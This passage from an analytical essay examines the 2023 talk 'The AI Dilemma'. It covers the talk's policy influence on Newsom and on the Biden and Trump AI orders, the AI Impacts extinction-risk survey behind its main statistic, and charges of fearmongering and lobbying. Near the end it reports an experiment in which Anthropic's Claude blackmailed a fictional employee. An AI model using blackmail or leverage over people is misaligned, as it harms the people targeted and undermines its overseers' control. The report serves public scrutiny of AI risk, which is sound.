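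The wording is so similar that coincidence seems unlikely. Newsom could have watched the video, heard the phrase from Harris at the Fairmont in June, or picked it up from an aide. Harris may have used the line elsewhere, so the shared wording does not prove that Newsom saw the talk, but it is a better clue than a shared opinion about testing or social media. The Center for Humane Technology lists two articles about the order on its *In the Press* page, which suggests that it saw some connection with its own work.

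The order itself has much less in common with the talk, which called for slowing the deployment of AI. Newsom told state agencies to study the benefits and risks of generative AI, write guidelines for buying and using it, train state employees and set up pilot projects. His office said in a press release, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*, that the guidelines would build on the same White House blueprint and NIST framework that Biden later cited. The release did not mention Harris, Raskin or CHT. Neither did the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* (2023), which recalled that Newsom had warned politicians in May against asserting themselves "without first seeking to understand." If the talk influenced Newsom, it seems to have affected how he described the problem more than what he did about it.

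Newsom interviewed Harris and Raskin on his podcast, *This is Gavin Newsom*, in May 2026. The description of the episode, *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Controlled?* (2026), lists a section on what California should do and promotes the pair's new film, *The AI Doc*. It does not mention the 2023 talk or the 2023 order. The episode shows that the two had access to Newsom by then, but it provides little evidence of what influenced him almost three years earlier.

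### What is left of Biden's order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it with dozens of other orders and memoranda, including the racial equity order it had cited. Three days later, in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the AI order.

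Soon after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute survived the review, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test their models for national security risks before public release. These agreements are voluntary, whereas Biden had made reporting compulsory.

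Trump signed his own AI security order on June 2, 2026. CSIS traces it to Mythos, a model Anthropic announced that April, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial companies. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Harris and Raskin had asked for something similar in 2023, but Hassett was responding to Mythos, which had frightened the government.

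*Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21 because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed less than two weeks later, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CSIS. The order mostly concerns cyberattacks, and Trump added a clause stating that its section on advanced models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Senator Mark Warner, who had met Harris in early 2023, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled."

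## Was the talk accurate, and was it fear-driven lobbying?

Critics of "The AI Dilemma" say it gained whatever influence it had by frightening people with bad information. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, called it "full of misinformation and nonsensical hyperbole." A communication researcher, she first attacked the talk in April 2023, soon after the video came out, mainly for its best-known statistic. Harris had said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

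### Where the statistic came from

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran in the summer of 2022. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. One question asked how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI, and that this would lead to extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%.

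That question had 162 respondents. Weiss-Blatt cites a count by Melanie Mitchell, the researcher who corrected Senator Murphy, showing that 81 of them gave a probability of 10% or more. That is exactly half, so Harris's arithmetic was right. But the 162 were 22% of the survey's respondents and less than 4% of the people AI Impacts had contacted. Weiss-Blatt objects that 81 people, some of them students, can't represent half of a field with hundreds of thousands of researchers.

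The small number of answers matters less than it seems to, because most respondents never saw the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group gives most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can ask more questions. In the following year's survey, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it, on average. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough for a claim about "half" of the respondents. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) complains that only 20% of respondents answered the question "at all," as if the rest had refused. It also seems to have picked the wrong question, since its 20% matches the 149 people who answered a more general one about AI causing extinction.

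Random assignment doesn't show how the 83% who never replied would have answered. The wording is a bigger problem, because Harris left out "disempowerment." A respondent who expected machines to run the world while people lived comfortably could have answered 10% without expecting anyone to die. Grace concedes that shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, and says some respondents wrote in that they had other catastrophes in mind.

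Harris also chose the question with the highest median answer. The more general question, about AI causing the same outcomes for any reason, had a median of 5%. Taken literally, these numbers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than AI causing extinction for any reason. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to people finding a more specific story easier to believe.

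Still, Harris could have based nearly the same claim on a much larger group. AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad," with human extinction as the example. Of those who answered, 48% put the chance at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

The plane comparison is the most misleading part. An aircraft engineer can base a 10% chance of a crash on test flights and accident records for a machine that exists. The AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built, and their estimates had no time limit. Grace herself writes that she sees little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. The survey is decent evidence that many published machine-learning researchers took the danger seriously in 2022, but it does little to show that the chance was really 10%.

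When the journalist Kara Swisher pressed Harris on the survey, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." According to The Daily Beast, he co-wrote a New York Times essay a few weeks later that used both the survey and the plane analogy.

### What later surveys found

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and released the results the following January. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers took part. Between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. This time 661 people answered the version Harris had relied on, four times as many as before, and their median was again 10%.

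The same researchers were more hopeful than the talk implied. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Several AI researchers distrusted the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many questions took a "doomer" perspective. Some were based on the assumption that machines able to outdo people at everything will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.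 Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

Another concern is that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, who tend to worry about extinction. Grace replies that much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents $50 each, to get answers from people who otherwise wouldn't reply. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress," so people with strong views on extinction had little extra reason to take part. Her best argument is that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a few worried enthusiasts. But this doesn't address Dietterich's objection, because people who have hardly thought about a risk are unlikely to have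 analysed it carefully.

A team at University College London got very different results by asking different questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the team polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and that 54% saw more benefits than risks while 9% saw more risks than benefits. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team explains that it also asked what worried respondents most about AI, and only 3% put existential risk first.

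This is consistent with Harris's statistic, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about false information, which more than half of the AI Impacts respondents also considered a serious concern. But the choice of question matters a lot, since someone who heard only Harris's number would probably think AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. The London survey is weakened by its low response rate, which Grace puts at 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey.

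*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This question was about policy and did not directly measure how likely researchers think extinction is. That position goes further than Harris and Raskin, who did not object to continued research.

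### How the forecasts have held up

The talk was most accurate about hacking. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Raskin pasted code from an email server into GPT, asked it to find weaknesses and write a program to exploit them, and got one that worked. This was a single demonstration, but by July 2026 the computer scientist Dawn Song had written that AI agents were finding and exploiting flaws in real software, and that without safeguards this could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. Her comment appears with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. Mythos, the model that alarmed Trump's advisers that spring, could also find and exploit software flaws.

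Harris and Raskin were also early in warning that AI would help build stronger AI. Their evidence in 2023 was thin. They had one method by which a model could write and select its own training data, and one experiment in which a model got a quarter of the code it was given to run two and a half times faster. Raskin admitted that nobody had yet fully applied this to a model's own code. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

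They were less accurate when they gave dates. Raskin was right that software could copy a voice from three seconds of audio, and he said scammers had begun doing this within a week of his thinking of it. But he also said 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks," so that nobody would know who they were talking to by phone or video. Banks, courts and newsrooms have more reason to doubt recordings than they did in 2023, but they still use them.

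He also predicted that 2024 would be the last human election, meaning that the side with more computing power would win from then on, with AI writing the messages, testing them on the whole population and running bots that befriend voters over several years. This prediction is harder to check because campaigns don't publish how much computing power they use. The richer side would also usually have more of it, so its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of money.

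Some of the talk's factual claims were wrong when Harris made them. He said there was no research on how to keep AI systems aligned with human wishes in the long term. Later in the talk, he complained that 30 people were building AI for every one working on safety, so research was scarce but did exist. He also said there were no laws against the harms of deepfakes, but fraud using a faked voice was already illegal. Weiss-Blatt cites Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that existing laws covered AI.

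The errors, including the chemistry claim that Murphy picked up, mostly made AI sound more alarming. But the talk was sometimes more careful than its reputation suggests. Raskin marvelled at a model that began answering questions in Persian after being trained to answer them only in English, but he made clear that its training data had included Persian. Google made a similar claim about Bengali that spring. Weiss-Blatt calls that claim disinformation because it suggested that the model had never been trained on the language.

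### Was it fearmongering?

Steven Levy of Wired saw the talk in New York and agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI. But Weiss-Blatt quotes him complaining that it is "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse." He compared the speakers' style to *Reefer Madness*, an old film that wildly exaggerated the dangers of cannabis.

Weiss-Blatt's own criticism is harsher. She argues that Harris and Raskin recycled the methods of *The Social Dilemma* by portraying software as a monster, blaming it for everything that had gone wrong and ignoring other causes. She calls this "Panic-as-a-Business" and thinks it distracts from bias, security flaws and companies' lack of accountability. She also quotes Harris telling *60 Minutes* in 2022 that outrageous and inflammatory language gets shared more.

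The charge of distraction is only partly fair. Harris and Raskin spent a good deal of the hour on scams, cyberattacks and a chatbot that gave terrible advice to a supposed 13-year-old, all present dangers. But Harris did tell the audience that he and Raskin were not talking about bias and fairness. He also said that a "Gollem" had no mind or goals of its own, though the monster's name was a strange choice because it suggests something alive.

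A Daily Beast essay argues that Harris and other critics of social media lost the public's attention when AI arrived, and "hastily adjusted their messaging" to compete with people predicting extinction. The essay places the talk a month after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but Harris and Raskin had given it in New York, Washington and San Francisco before the letter appeared. Its stronger point is that too much caution also does harm, and it gives the example of opposition to nuclear power, which led to more carbon emissions.

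Both critics emphasize an interview in which Harris told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he would have refused an AI cure for the cancer that killed his mother if the only way to get it led to everyone's extinction a year later. Weiss-Blatt presents this as an argument against looking to AI for help with cancer, but almost anyone would refuse on those terms. The real disagreement is over whether we face that choice. Harris is open to criticism on this point, because he replied "But it's real" when Swisher called it a dinner-party question.

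Harris anticipated the charge of fearmongering. He told the San Francisco audience that he didn't want to "dump bad news on the world," but that people couldn't avoid the dark side of the technology without looking at it. He and Raskin also named benefits, such as a homemade Spanish tutor and future medical discoveries, but these took up only a few minutes of the hour.

A speaker can set out to frighten people about a real danger, so a frightening talk isn't necessarily wrong. Many people inside AI companies now say similar things. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Harris had said almost exactly that about the race to deploy. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than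 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the view of a top researcher at the company, whose colleague had resigned over similar fears. These people may be mistaken too, and their warnings don't excuse the talk's loose statistics, but they do make it harder to dismiss its main warning as the invention of two outsiders.

The argument has since extended to *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in March 2026. According to Weiss-Blatt, its producers told Harris on his podcast that they decided to make their next film about AI because they had watched "The AI Dilemma." She objects that Roher presents Harris as a moderate between the doomers and the enthusiasts, and ends the film with Harris's call to action.

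She also objects to a scene about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish says it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's staff went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. Viewers should have been told this, although an artificial test can still reveal something worrying.

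### Was it lobbying?

Harris and Raskin openly tried to get the government to act. That can count as lobbying in everyday speech, but US law defines the term more narrowly.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers communications with certain federal officials, on behalf of a client or employer, about legislation, regulations, executive orders and other federal policy. It excludes public speeches and publications. The act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one such contact as part of paid work for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Tax law has a separate test for charities such as CHT, which may lobby as long as it isn't a substantial part of what they do. Under that test, only attempts to influence legislation count as lobbying, so pressing for an executive order does not.

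The video and podcast were therefore public persuasion, not lobbying. CHT did urge viewers to call their representatives, but to ask for hearings rather than support for a bill. A private showing for officials is harder to classify. Using the slides to explain how language models work would be a briefing, but using the same slides to ask a White House official to back liability for developers could be a lobbying contact.

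Harris came closest to lobbying when he discussed regulatory proposals with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is part of the Executive Office of the President. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers everyone who works there, but a few such conversations would not make him a lobbyist unless lobbying took up enough of his working time. Registered lobbyists report to Congress every quarter, and charities report their lobbying spending on their tax returns, so CHT's filings are a better guide to its legal position than the talk.

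### Who has an interest?

Weiss-Blatt reports that the Future of Life Institute gave CHT $500,000 for "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community" ("X-risk" means existential risk). The institute organised the open letter calling for a pause, which Harris signed, and most of its 2021 budget came from Elon Musk's foundation. The grant's stated purpose supports the critics' view that CHT is part of a campaign. But Weiss-Blatt doesn't date the grant, so we can't conclude from it that anyone paid for the 2023 talk or told Harris what to say.

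The critics have interests too. Weiss-Blatt wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies and publishes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, so she would have less to write about if the panic ended. She quotes the Center for Data Innovation, which accused the news media of competing to make the most outlandish claims about AI. The centre is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation and gets some funding from technology companies.

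AI companies may benefit when people fear their products. Weiss-Blatt argued in 2023 that frightening talk from OpenAI's Sam Altman was marketing, because investors and customers want the most powerful technology. If she is right, Harris and Raskin may have given free publicity to the companies they wanted to slow down.
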